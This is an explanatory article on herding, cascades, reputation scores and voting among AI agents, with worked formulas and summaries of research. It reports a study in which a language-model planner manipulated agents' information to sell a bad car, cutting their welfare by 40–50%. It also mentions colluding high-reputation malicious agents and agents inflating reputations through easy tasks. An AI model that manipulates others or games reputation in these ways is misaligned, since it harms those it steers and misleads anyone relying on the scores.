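# Herding and specialisation in reputation, citation and voting systems among AI agents

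## What are reputation, citation and voting systems among AI agents?

Reputation, citation and voting systems let a group of AI agents pool their judgements about each other and each other's work. A reputation score summarises how an agent's past work turned out. A citation or selection count records how often others have used an item, and a vote combines many opinions into one decision. Because agents can see the results, these systems also influence whom they consult, what they read and which answers they support. They can lead agents to specialise and build on each other's work. They can also lead all the agents to adopt the same answer, whether it is good or bad.

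### Agents, and why they need signals

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to produce text in reply to text. An agent is a language model that can also act. According to *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), agents extend language models with planning, tools such as a search engine or a place to run code, and memory that lasts from one exchange to the next. These additions let an agent work through a long task, hand part of it to another agent and read what other agents have written.

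*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes several options for an agent with a task to complete. The agent can do the work itself, pass it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows fully, pass it to an agent it already trusts, or try one it has never worked with. The last option is the hardest, and it comes up more often as agents from different providers interact across companies. *TrustFlow* (2026) describes the problem as choosing the right agent from a marketplace of millions.

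In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) describe a deployment of about ten thousand research agents, too many for any one agent to read everything the others write. They also warn that a large group without institutions duplicates effort and tends to herd. Leaving out reputation, citation and voting signals therefore does not guarantee that a group will avoid the problems those signals can cause.

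### Reputation scores

The simplest reputation score in wide use comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, who designed it for online trade between strangers:

score = (successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2)

An agent with seven successes and one failure scores (7 + 1) / (7 + 1 + 2) = 0.8. Its raw success rate is 7/8, or 0.875. The score is lower because the formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every agent's record. This gives the expected success rate given the agent's record, assuming that every possible rate was equally likely beforehand. A newcomer therefore scores 0.5, and one success raises its score to 2/3, which is still below the score of the agent with the longer record, despite that agent's one failure. As a record grows, the imaginary results matter less and the score approaches the raw rate.

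Agents change, so Jøsang and Ismail also proposed a forgetting factor that reduces the weight of old evidence each time new evidence comes in. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to language-model agents that negotiate repeatedly with the same partners. After each game, an agent counts its partner's good and bad acts. A program then scales the counts so that the game adds at most one unit of evidence, and multiplies all older evidence by 0.9. Total evidence therefore stays below ten units and every score stays between 1/12 and 11/12, so new evidence can still change the score of an agent with a long record.

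In that experiment each agent keeps its scores private. Tomašev and colleagues use "reputation" for an agent's public, checkable history and "trust" for the private threshold that a delegating agent sets for a particular task. An agent with an excellent reputation can still fall below the threshold for a risky task. *ERC-8004*, a draft standard by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), proposes a way to record reputation publicly. An agent that accepts a task authorises the client agent to rate the result, and other agents can look up the feedback before they choose whom to hire.

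A good score can still mislead. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can inflate its record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. An agent can also earn a reputation honestly and then use it to cheat. Jøsang and Ismail describe how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, built by praising each other and making honest sales first. A single score also doesn't show what an agent is good at, so *TrustFlow* replaces it with a list of scores, one for each field.

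### Citations and selection counts

Counts attach more often to items, such as papers, methods, songs or answers, than to agents. In the research community described in *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, 2025), a public registry lists each agent's accepted papers and the citations each paper has received, and agents search it for collaborators. Recommendations, downloads and selections are also usually counted per item.

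Unlike the reputation formula, counts have no term for failure. A citation total can only rise, so a paper that ten agents used with success has the same total as one that ten agents used without success. Early items also have more time to collect citations than late ones.

### Votes

The choice of voting rule can change the outcome, as an invented example shows. Ten agents must move an old program into a new programming language. They can translate the code line by line, rewrite it from the manual, or write tests first and then produce code until the tests pass. Four agents prefer translation and rank rewriting second. Three prefer rewriting, three prefer starting with tests, and all six rank translation last.

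Under simple voting, each agent casts one vote and the method with the most votes wins. Under ranked voting, each agent orders all the options. A common version gives points by rank. *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems* (2026) uses 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for four candidates, which becomes 2, 1 and 0 for three. A weighted vote multiplies each ballot by some measure of the voter. Suppose the three agents who favour tests first each have eight successes and no failures, which gives them a score of 0.9, while the other seven are newcomers with a score of 0.5.

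| Rule | Translation | Rewriting | Tests first | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 4 | 3 | 3 | Translation |
| Ranked (2, 1, 0 points) | 8 | 13 | 9 | Rewriting |
| Weighted by reputation | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 | Tests first |

The same ten opinions produce three different winners depending on the voting rule, and would produce none under a strict majority rule, which requires the support of more than half of the agents. Kaesberg and colleagues class majority rule as a consensus rule, along with rules that require two thirds of the agents or all of them. Under these rules, agents keep talking until enough of them agree. The researchers also tested cumulative voting, in which each agent spreads up to 25 points over the answers, and approval voting, in which each agent can back any number of answers. With a small Llama 3 model, approval voting failed to settle on an answer in 59% of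 cases, because the agents often approved everything.

Voting systems can weight an agent's vote by its confidence as well as by its past record. Language models' stated confidence tends to be too high, and *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) cites a comparison in which votes weighted by corrected confidence did slightly better than equal votes or votes weighted by stated confidence.

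Weighting votes by agents' past records brings the risks of reputation systems into voting. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes ten agents who must find the centre of a circle. Seven honest agents answer correctly, but three malicious agents with high reputations agree on a wrong answer, which wins if their combined weight exceeds that of the seven. If the weights are scores from the basic formula, this can happen only when the honest agents have low scores. Three scores always total less than 3, so the seven would have to average below 0.43, which is lower than a newcomer's score. A malicious minority can win more easily in systems that distribute weight more unevenly. Zhang and colleagues also cap the combined weight of agents that run on the same underlying model, because these agents are likely to make the same mistakes, which makes their agreement weak evidence.

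### The feedback loop

Scores, counts and running vote totals all become part of a loop once agents can see them while they are still choosing:

1. An agent judges something, such as a method, a paper or another agent.
2. Its judgement changes a public number.
3. The next agent sees the new number along with the thing itself.
4. That agent judges in turn, and the number changes again.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, built a simple version of the loop. An agent sees 48 song titles, each with the number of recommendations it has so far. It picks four, reads their lyrics and decides which to recommend. Each recommendation adds one to that song's count before the next agent arrives. The count can influence both which songs an agent reads and how favourably it judges them. A song that no agent picks cannot gain a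 recommendation, however good its lyrics are.

In a feedback loop, every agent's answer becomes part of the evidence for the next agent, so a small early difference can grow. An agent can also be influenced without a loop. If an experimenter shows it an invented majority, it may give way, but its answer doesn't affect what other agents see.

### Ten agents, two endings

Suppose the ten agents with the old program choose a method one after another instead of voting together, and a shared board shows how many have picked each method. The first two agents happen to be among the four who favour translation, so the board shows two picks for translation and none for the other two methods. The third agent favours writing tests first. That preference is its private signal, meaning what it knows or judges before it sees what others chose. However, it takes the two earlier picks as a sign that translation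 works, and chooses it too. The fourth agent sees three picks for translation, the fifth sees four, and eventually all ten have chosen it. The board now appears to show ten endorsements, although six of the agents had privately ranked translation last.

Those six were herding, because they chose what others chose and gave their private signals less weight than they would have alone. Conformity is narrower. An agent conforms when it changes its stated answer towards that of its peers. If the fifth agent had already written "tests first" in the group's discussion and switched after looking at the board, it conformed. An agent can herd without having stated a different view. Neither word implies a mistake, since the others may have been right.

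Suppose they were wrong, and translation works badly for the parts of the program that handle the database. The board still ranks translation first because it counts choices. An eleventh agent sees one method with ten users and two with none, and has no results from the other two to compare. The agent that chose first may also become the one others ask about everything, because so many followed it. This is status lock-in, in which a ranking persists even though it no longer reflects quality, or never did. Asaria and colleagues expect the same danger in research communities, where lasting records can let early winners accumulate advantages unrelated to merit.

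The other ending starts with the same agents and methods, but the board lists test results for each part of the program and omits how many agents chose each method. Each agent begins with the method it prefers. Agent 2, a translator, succeeds with five out of five pieces of numerical code and one out of four pieces of database code. By the basic formula, it scores 6/7, or 0.86, on numerical code and 2/6, or 0.33, on the database. Agent 7, which writes tests first, has the opposite record, so its two scores are reversed. Other agents start to bring their database questions to agent 7, which gains experience with databases and keeps notes in its memory. A third agent becomes the one to ask about the user interface.

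Specialisation is a lasting division of work of this kind, in which agents concentrate on different tasks or approaches. It is useful when it improves the group's results. A group could also split into three camps that each apply a favourite method to everything, and that division might last for years without improving results. The type of score also matters, because a board that showed only overall scores would make agents 2 and 7 look interchangeable. Each has six successes and three failures across all its work, which gives both a score of 7/11, or 0.64.

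### Measuring concentration

Researchers often describe the result of such a loop by how unequally the votes, citations or questions are distributed. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items have equal shares and approaches 1 when one item out of many has everything. Hashemi and colleagues calculate it by adding up the absolute differences between the shares of every pair of items, counting each pair in both directions, and dividing the total by twice the number of items.

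If four methods receive 10, 6, 3 and 1 of 20 votes, their shares are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The shares in the six pairs differ by 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.10, which add up to 1.5, or 3.0 with each pair counted twice. Dividing by 8 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.375. The coefficient would be 0 if each method had five votes, and 0.75, the highest value possible with four methods, if one method had all 20.

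If the method with 10 votes and the method with 1 swapped totals, the Gini coefficient would still be 0.375, even if the best method had gone from first place to last. The coefficient is also the same for both endings of the invented case. In the first, every question about the database goes to the agent that happened to choose first, and in the second, to agent 7, which is good at databases. Both patterns have a coefficient of 0.9, the maximum for ten agents.

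Telling them apart requires a measure of quality that the loop has not affected, such as test results or the choices of agents who never saw the counts. For each language model, Hashemi and colleagues ran a separate population without visible counts and used its choices as the baseline, because popularity can be about equally unequal in two populations that favour entirely different songs.

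## Why would a rational agent ignore what it knows and follow others?

When the ten agents with the old program chose a method one after another, the third agent gave up its own preference because two others had already picked translation. This can be a sound decision, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) worked out when in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. They define an informational cascade as beginning when an agent does best to follow earlier choices regardless of its private signal. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model the same year.

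One example is a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper. No referee judges quality perfectly, so the earlier rejection is evidence against the paper. A third referee who hears of two rejections has even more reason to reject it, although the first rejection may have strongly influenced the second.

### The cascade model

Agents choose in a fixed order between two options, A and B, which are equally likely to be the better one. Each agent receives a private signal that points to the better option with probability q > 1/2, and errors in the signals are independent across agents. Each agent sees all the earlier choices but none of the earlier signals. It gains only from its own correct choice, and if the evidence is exactly balanced, it follows its own signal.

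Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a simple result here. Each signal for A multiplies the odds that A is better by q/(1 − q), and each signal for B divides them by the same amount. For an agent that knows of *a* signals for A and *b* signals for B:

odds that A is better = (q / (1 − q))^(a − b)

Only the difference between the two numbers matters. With q = 0.7, a lead of one signal makes the odds 7 to 3, a probability of 0.7. A lead of two makes them 49 to 9, a probability of 0.845. Suppose the first two agents both choose A:

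1. Agent 1 has nothing but its own signal and follows it, so the others can infer that its signal was for A.
2. Agent 2 would have chosen B if its signal had been for B, because the two signals would have cancelled out and it would have followed its own. Its choice therefore reveals a second signal for A.
3. Agent 3 receives a signal for B. It now knows of two signals for A and one for B, so A is still better with probability 0.7, and it chooses A. It would also have chosen A with a signal for A, so its choice reveals nothing.
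4. Agent 4 sees three choices for A but can learn only from the first two. It is in the same position as agent 3 and also chooses A, as does every agent after it.

If the first two agents disagree, their signals cancel out and agent 3 is in the same position as agent 1. A lead of one choice is too small to start a cascade because a single contrary signal balances it, but a lead of two is enough. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that agents don't need the full history, because the difference between the two totals gives them the same information. A board of running totals can therefore produce a cascade as easily as a complete log.

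Banerjee's model has a continuous range of options, only one of which gives a reward. As Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain in their survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, some of his agents have no signal, and the rest have one that is either exactly right or worthless. An option close to the right one gives no reward, so agents copy an earlier choice exactly, and they can again settle on a wrong option.

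### How often the cascade is wrong

The chance of a wrong cascade follows from taking the agents in pairs. Both members of a pair have correct signals with probability q², which starts a correct cascade. Both have wrong signals with probability (1 − q)², which starts a wrong one. Otherwise they split, and the next pair begins from the same position. The probability that the cascade is wrong is therefore:

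(1 − q)² / (q² + (1 − q)²)

| Signal accuracy (q) | Agent alone is wrong | Cascade is wrong | Cascade has begun within ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 31% | 97% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 15.5% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 6% | more than 99% |

The formula doesn't include the number of agents, so with q = 0.6 even a group of ten thousand settles on the worse option 31% of the time, although their combined signals would almost certainly identify the better one. Near-unanimous support in such a group results from a lead of two signals.

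A small change to the rules can make a wrong cascade much more likely. In the 1992 model, an agent facing balanced evidence tosses a coin, which raises the chance of a wrong cascade at q = 0.7 from 15.5% to about 25%. If agent 1 chooses A, agent 2 may have a signal for B and still choose A because of the coin toss. Agent 3 cannot distinguish that choice from one based on a signal for A.

A slightly better-informed first agent can also make the group worse off. Suppose agent 1 is right 71% of the time and everyone else 70%. Agent 2 then has reason to copy agent 1 even when its own signal disagrees, and so does everyone after it. The group depends on one signal and is wrong 29% of the time, nearly twice as often as when all the agents were equally accurate. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues mentions an old remedy from the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, where judges voted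 in order from most junior to most senior. Among AI agents, the equivalent would be to let those with the highest reputation scores choose last.

### Why following is best for each agent and bad for the group

Agent 3, with its signal for B, is right 70% of the time if it follows the first two agents and 30% of the time if it follows its signal. An agent that cares only about its own result would therefore follow the others. But if agent 3 followed its signal, it would put a third signal on the record for later agents to use. Economists call this an information externality, because revealing the signal benefits later agents but makes agent 3 less likely to be right.

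Hiding the early choices for a while can reduce the problem. If the first eleven agents choose without seeing one another, each is right 70% of the time, and all eleven choices reveal signals. A twelfth agent that sees these choices and follows the majority is wrong about 8% of the time, roughly half the rate for a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that such a delay may serve society better than letting each agent see the choices before it. However, the delay makes early agents less accurate. Agent 3 would have been right 78% of the time if it had seen the first two choices.

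### What breaks a cascade

Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, a little more can overturn it. If someone publishes a single new signal for B, as accurate as any one agent's, the lead of two shrinks to one and the next agent uses its own signal again. This is true even after a million agents have chosen A, since almost none of them added any evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect for a line of 1,000 agents with signals that are right 75% of the time. Without public information, the group was in the correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public signal per thousand agents raised that to 86%, and an average of ten raised it to 98%.

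#### Very strong private signals

A cascade also ends if some agent has a private signal strong enough to outweigh the record. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) distinguishes between bounded and unbounded private signals. Signals are bounded if there is a limit to how confident any one of them can make an agent, and unbounded if an agent can, with some small probability, receive one that makes it arbitrarily close to certain, in either direction. In a 1996 version of the paper, Smith and Sørensen proved that agents can herd on the wrong option if and only if signals are bounded.

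The survey gives an example of each kind. In both, the signal is a number s between 0 and 1, and high numbers are more common when A is better:

- **Bounded:** s has density 1/2 + s if A is better and 3/2 − s if B is. Even the highest signal gives odds of only 3 to 1 for A, so a record with odds above 3 to 1 for B outweighs every possible signal.
- **Unbounded:** the densities are 2s and 2 − 2s. A signal of 0.99 gives odds of 99 to 1, and if A is better, about 2% of agents receive one at least that strong. However long the run of choices for B, some later agent can have good reason to break it.

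Smith and Sørensen distinguish a herd, in which all agents choose alike from some point on, from a cascade, in which they ignore their own signals. With unbounded signals, a herd still forms, but on the right option. The herd may take a very long time to form, and according to the survey, very slow learning can look the same as no learning.

An AI agent might get a very strong signal from a decisive test. An agent that runs the translated program on the real database and sees it fail has good reason to disregard ten earlier choices. But tests take time and computing power. According to the survey, if agents must spend even a little to acquire private signals, they eventually stop acquiring them, and the group stops learning even where strong signals would have been available.

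Agents with different goals can also run into what Smith and Sørensen call confounded learning. Each type of agent keeps splitting its choices between two options, and the record of past choices no longer helps anyone decide which is better. A group can therefore stop learning even while its members continue to make different choices.

#### Seeing only some of the others

*Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues, 2011) studies agents who each see only some of their predecessors. If private signals can be arbitrarily strong ("unbounded"), the group still learns the truth, provided that later agents don't keep relying on the same few early ones. For example, if everyone watches only the first ten agents, nobody learns from the agents who come after them.

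With bounded signals, partial observation usually isn't enough for a group to learn. The group can fail when every agent sees only the two or three before it. It can succeed if a few agents throughout the line see so little of the others that they keep relying on their own signals, while the rest see everyone before them. The isolated agents supply fresh evidence, which the others use. The share of isolated agents can shrink towards zero as the group grows, as long as new ones keep appearing.

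#### Sharing reasons or confidence

Cascades arise because agents see each other's choices but not the signals behind them. If agents also publish their signals, each one adds evidence, even when it chooses against its own signal. A long enough run of contrary signals then reverses the group's choice, and a large enough group almost always ends up choosing correctly. In the old program example, agent 3 would choose translation but also report the failed test that made it prefer another method. Publishing signals works less well among agents that run on the same language model, because it depends on agents making independent errors.

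Agents can report their confidence instead of their reasons, but a coarse confidence scale may reveal less than a simple choice between A and B. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues considers agents who report a number between 0 (certainly B) and 1 (certainly A), with a penalty equal to the squared distance from the truth. If the scale has only its two ends, an agent with a 70% accurate signal reports the end its signal favours, at an expected penalty of 0.3. If the scale also has a midpoint of 0.5, the first agent chooses the midpoint whatever its signal, because the expected penalty is only 0.25. Its report reveals nothing about its signal, so every later agent faces the same choice and also reports 0.5.

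A five-point scale reduces the typical error of the group's final report from 0.5 to less than 0.2. Agents whose signals are right only 51% of the time need a much finer scale, and for them 49 points work no better than three.

### Do language models follow the trend?

In the cascade model, agents reason perfectly from what others chose. Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models also reason this way in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They reran an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had carried out with 32 finance professionals in London, using four models from 2024 and early 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

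Eight traders deal in an asset that is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. A white signal means the asset is probably worth 100, a blue one means it is probably worth 0, and each is right 70% of the time. In every round, all the traders state whether they would buy, sell or not trade on seeing each colour. A computer then picks one trader, gives it a signal and carries out its decision. The others see the trade but not the signal. Because every trader answers for both colours, the researchers can see directly when one would ignore its signal.

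If the price fully reflects each trade, it already includes the evidence from earlier choices, so traders should always act on their own signals. If it moves too slowly, following the trend is sometimes profitable. A price that stays at 50 recreates the cascade model, in which traders should follow the trend once buys and sells differ by two. The table gives shares of all decisions, averaged over the four models. The shares of professionals who followed the trend are estimates that Hansen and Lee (2026) added in a later draft.

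| Price | Following the trend was best for the models | Professionals acted on both signals | Models acted on both signals | Professionals followed the trend | Models followed the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves fully | Never | 46% | 61% | 5% | 0% |
| Moves too slowly | 37% | 51% | 97% | 6% | 0% |
| Stays at 50 | 38% | Not tested | Over 99% | Not tested | 0% |

The models never followed the trend, even when doing so would have been profitable. Hansen and Lee call acting on one's own signal "rational", but in more than a third of decisions under the second and third price rules it was a mistake. In nearly two thirds of their explanations, the models worked out the asset's value from the signal alone. In one session, for example, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that a blue signal made the asset worth 30, since it had a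 30% chance of being worth 100, and decided to sell on blue. Given the earlier trades, the asset was worth about 83 even with a blue signal, so buying was better.

The same gap explains why the models sometimes traded against the trend when the price moved fully. Once the price rose above 70, a model that ignored the earlier trades valued the asset below its price whichever signal it received, so it sold.

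The results stayed much the same when Hansen and Lee told the models to act as professional traders trained to maximise profits, or as perfectly rational agents. The models' behaviour did change in a separate version, in which the prompt told them whenever following the herd was the best choice. With a slow-moving price, they then followed the herd in 47% of decisions, although doing so was best in 82%, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Nova Pro still never followed the herd under that price rule. This version shows that most of the models will herd when told that they should, but not that they can work out when to do so.

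Hansen and Lee also simulated longer markets with the slow-moving price, and the results illustrate the conflict between individual and group interests. The average gap between the price and the asset's true value shrank to zero when every trader acted on its own signal. When every trader instead maximised its expected profit, the price moved towards the true value faster at first, but the average gap never closed because wrong signals started a cascade in some markets.

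The models' independence may come partly from how the experiment presents the evidence. Giving an exact accuracy of 70% encourages a quick calculation that ignores everyone else. Agents that judge songs beside a popularity count, as in the experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, have no such figure. Even in the trading experiment, changing the colours so that red meant good news and green meant bad reduced the share of decisions that followed both signals under the slow-moving price from about 98% to 51%. Claude 3.5 traded the wrong way every time and Llama 3 began to herd, while Claude 3.7 behaved much as before.

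### Steering the herd

In practice, a search engine or recommendation system often controls how accurate agents' private signals are. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) adds a planner with this control to the cascade model. Before each agent chooses, the planner sets the accuracy of that agent's signal, anywhere from 50% (useless) to 100%, and incurs a penalty for changing it from a normal level. The planner cannot lie and knows no more than the agents do, and the agents can see the accuracy it has chosen.

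After two agents with signal accuracy q = 0.7 choose A, the probability that A is better, given the public record, is 0.845. The next agent will use its own signal only if that signal is at least 84.5% accurate. The planner can therefore keep the group learning by setting the accuracy just above that level, or stop it by setting the accuracy just below.

When the record is nearly balanced, a planner that wants agents to choose correctly should buy a perfect signal if the price is low enough. When the record leans further one way, the planner should pay for just enough accuracy for the next agent to use its signal. When the record leans very strongly one way, the planner should stop paying and let the cascade continue.

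A planner that wants everyone to choose A, whether or not A is better, may pay for more accurate signals when the record is close to a cascade on B, in the hope that one of them favours A. If the record already favours A but could still change, the planner makes the signals just weak enough that the agents ignore them and choose A.

Arghal and colleagues then had language models play both the planner and the agents, who were deciding whether to buy a new car. For most states of the record, the model planner's choices were within 10% of the mathematical optimum. When the car was bad and the planner's goal was to sell it, the planner reduced the agents' welfare by 40% to 50% compared with leaving the signals alone.

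The agents in these simulations reacted too little to signals that agreed with their prior beliefs and too much to signals that contradicted them, so they needed a stronger record than a perfect reasoner would to enter a cascade. This fits the trading experiment, in which models also gave their own signals too much weight. However, it did not protect the agents from the model planner, which kept paying to influence them when, in theory, it should have stopped, because a surprising signal could still change their minds.

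## When does a vote among agents beat its best member?

Agents that vote without seeing each other's choices each contribute their own signal, unlike agents in a cascade. Their combined vote can be far more accurate than any single agent, but it can also be less accurate than the best agent alone. Which of these happens depends mainly on whether the agents make the same mistakes and how much they differ in ability.

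### The jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is likely to be right. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two options, each voter has the same probability of being right, above 1/2, and their errors are independent. The survey *Jury theorems* separates two conclusions: larger groups are more likely to choose correctly than smaller ones, and the probability of a correct choice approaches 1 as the group grows.

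If three voters are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648. This probability rises to 0.753 with 11 voters and to about 0.98 with 101.

When the same agents choose one after another, each seeing the earlier choices, a long sequence settles on the better option only 69% of the time. A simultaneous vote does better than that with just seven voters, and adding more improves it further. The theorem also implies that adding voters makes the result worse when each is right less than half the time. If each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right only 25% of the time.

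When all the voters are equally good, beating the best member is the same as beating any member. Beating the best member is much harder when one voter is much better than the rest. If one agent is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, a majority vote of the three is right 79% of the time, so the group would do better to ask the first agent alone. A majority vote needs about 40 independent voters at 60% to match one voter at 90%.

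### Shared mistakes

Agents that run on the same model, or on models trained on similar text, tend to get the same questions wrong. The correlation r between two agents' errors measures this. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together. If two agents are each wrong 40% of the time and r = 0.3, then when one is wrong, the other is wrong 58% of the time.

Correlation makes the share of correct votes swing more widely from question to question, as it would in a smaller group. The effective number of voters is the size of the independent group whose vote share would vary by the same amount:

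effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.3, 100 voters carry the information of about 3. The effective number can never exceed 1/r, however many voters join. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) turns it into an estimate of the majority's accuracy:

accuracy ≈ Φ((p − 1/2) / √(p(1 − p) / effective number))

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The table applies the estimate to voters who are right 60% of the time.

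| Voters | Majority right if errors are independent | Effective number at r = 0.3 | Majority right at r = 0.3 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 1.9 | 61% |
| 11 | 75% | 2.8 | 63% |
| 101 | 98% | 3.3 | 64% |

The effective number reflects how much the vote share varies over all questions, but groups with the same average accuracy and the same r can fail at very different rates. Suppose voters in one group are right 87% of the time on half of the questions and 33% of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy is 60% and r is about 0.3. Voters in a second group have the same average and r, but are right 73.5% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 6% of the time on the rest. If both groups are very large, the first gets half of all questions wrong, which is worse than a single voter, while the second gets only a fifth wrong.

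*Odds Law* (2026) states the general rule that, as a group grows, its error rate approaches the share of questions on which a typical member is more likely to be wrong than right. Extra voters cannot help with those questions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proposed a more modest jury theorem, which replaces full independence with premises that are easier to defend. Under it, large groups still do better than small ones but remain fallible. The even split above shows that some such premises are needed, because without them a large group can do worse than one voter.

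A vote can only return an answer that some member gave, so under any voting rule it fails whenever every member is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2%, because these correlations do not determine how often a whole group fails together.

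The format of the questions also matters. When Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. When the models had to write their own answers instead, there were ten questions that every model got wrong. Most studies of voting use multiple-choice tests, which may therefore make groups of agents look safer than they are.

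### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Two good models often agree because both are right, so Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a public leaderboard with 71 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer to 60% of these questions, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

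Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They calculated how often two models agree, subtracted the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divided the difference by its maximum possible value. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The score rose as models became more capable.

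Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. In a reputation system where agents rate each other, an agent could therefore gain standing by making the same mistakes as its raters.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such similarity weakens a vote. Nine models from seven developers, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, judged 1,000 items in each of four tests. In three tests, the models judged how sentences relate to each other, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. In the fourth, they chose the better of two chatbot replies.

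| Test | Effective number of judges | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same task with other sentences (SNLI) | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which explanation is more plausible? (AlphaNLI) | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which reply is better? (RewardBench) | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

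The vote never beat the best judge by more than 0.2 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Even when all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9% of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike.

Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. Pairs from the same developer had only slightly more similar errors than other pairs, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers, with Claude and Gemini the most similar of all. Kohli estimates that panels of people have an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8 on the three sentence tests. However, Kohli drew labels at random from the 100 available for each item, so the estimate leaves out any consistent habits of individual people.

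Models' errors are also more correlated than people's in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

### Several models or one model many times?

A system can collect many votes from one model, because language models choose their words partly at random and give different answers on different attempts. Voting removes random slips, such as an occasional error in addition, but not a misconception that the model repeats on most attempts.

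*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that the errors in two rough numerical estimates correlated at 0.91 when the same model made both and 0.59 when different models did. By the formula for the effective number, 30 estimates from one model are worth only 1.1 independent ones, and 30 from different models only 1.65.

Combining models' estimates works best when the models err in opposite directions. Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the Machines*, asked three models to estimate the weights of people and objects and the prices of products from photographs. The median of the three models' answers was better than any single model. In one example, two models guessed a person's weight too low and the third guessed too high, so the middle estimate was closer than any model's own. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes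 a model's answers more random, gave no significant benefit.

The gain from voting depends on whether the models are about equally good. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models and compared each group's majority with its best member. On a hard test, the majority was on average 10 percentage points less accurate, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. Chen then compared groups of similarly accurate models with repeated answers from the single best model. Three votes from different models were on average 2.7 points more accurate than three from the best model, and their errors correlated at 0.42 instead of 0.80. On a mathematics test, where different models made more similar errors, the advantage shrank to 2 points and was not statistically significant.

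A group of different models does modestly better than copies of one good model if the other models are nearly as good. Adding a much weaker model for variety usually makes an equally weighted vote worse.

### Giving better agents more weight

Unequal ability is less of a problem if the rule gives better agents more weight. When errors are independent and the accuracies are known, there is an exact answer, which *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits to Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush in 1982. In a choice between two options, the best weight for a voter who is right with probability p is:

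weight = log(p / (1 − p))

Each vote multiplies the odds, as each signal does in the cascade model, but the factor is the voter's own p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of weights. A voter with p = 0.9 multiplies the odds by 9, and a voter with p = 0.6 multiplies them by 1.5. Five voters with p = 0.6 who agree multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or 7.6, which is not enough to outweigh the voter with p = 0.9, but six multiply them by 11.4, which is.

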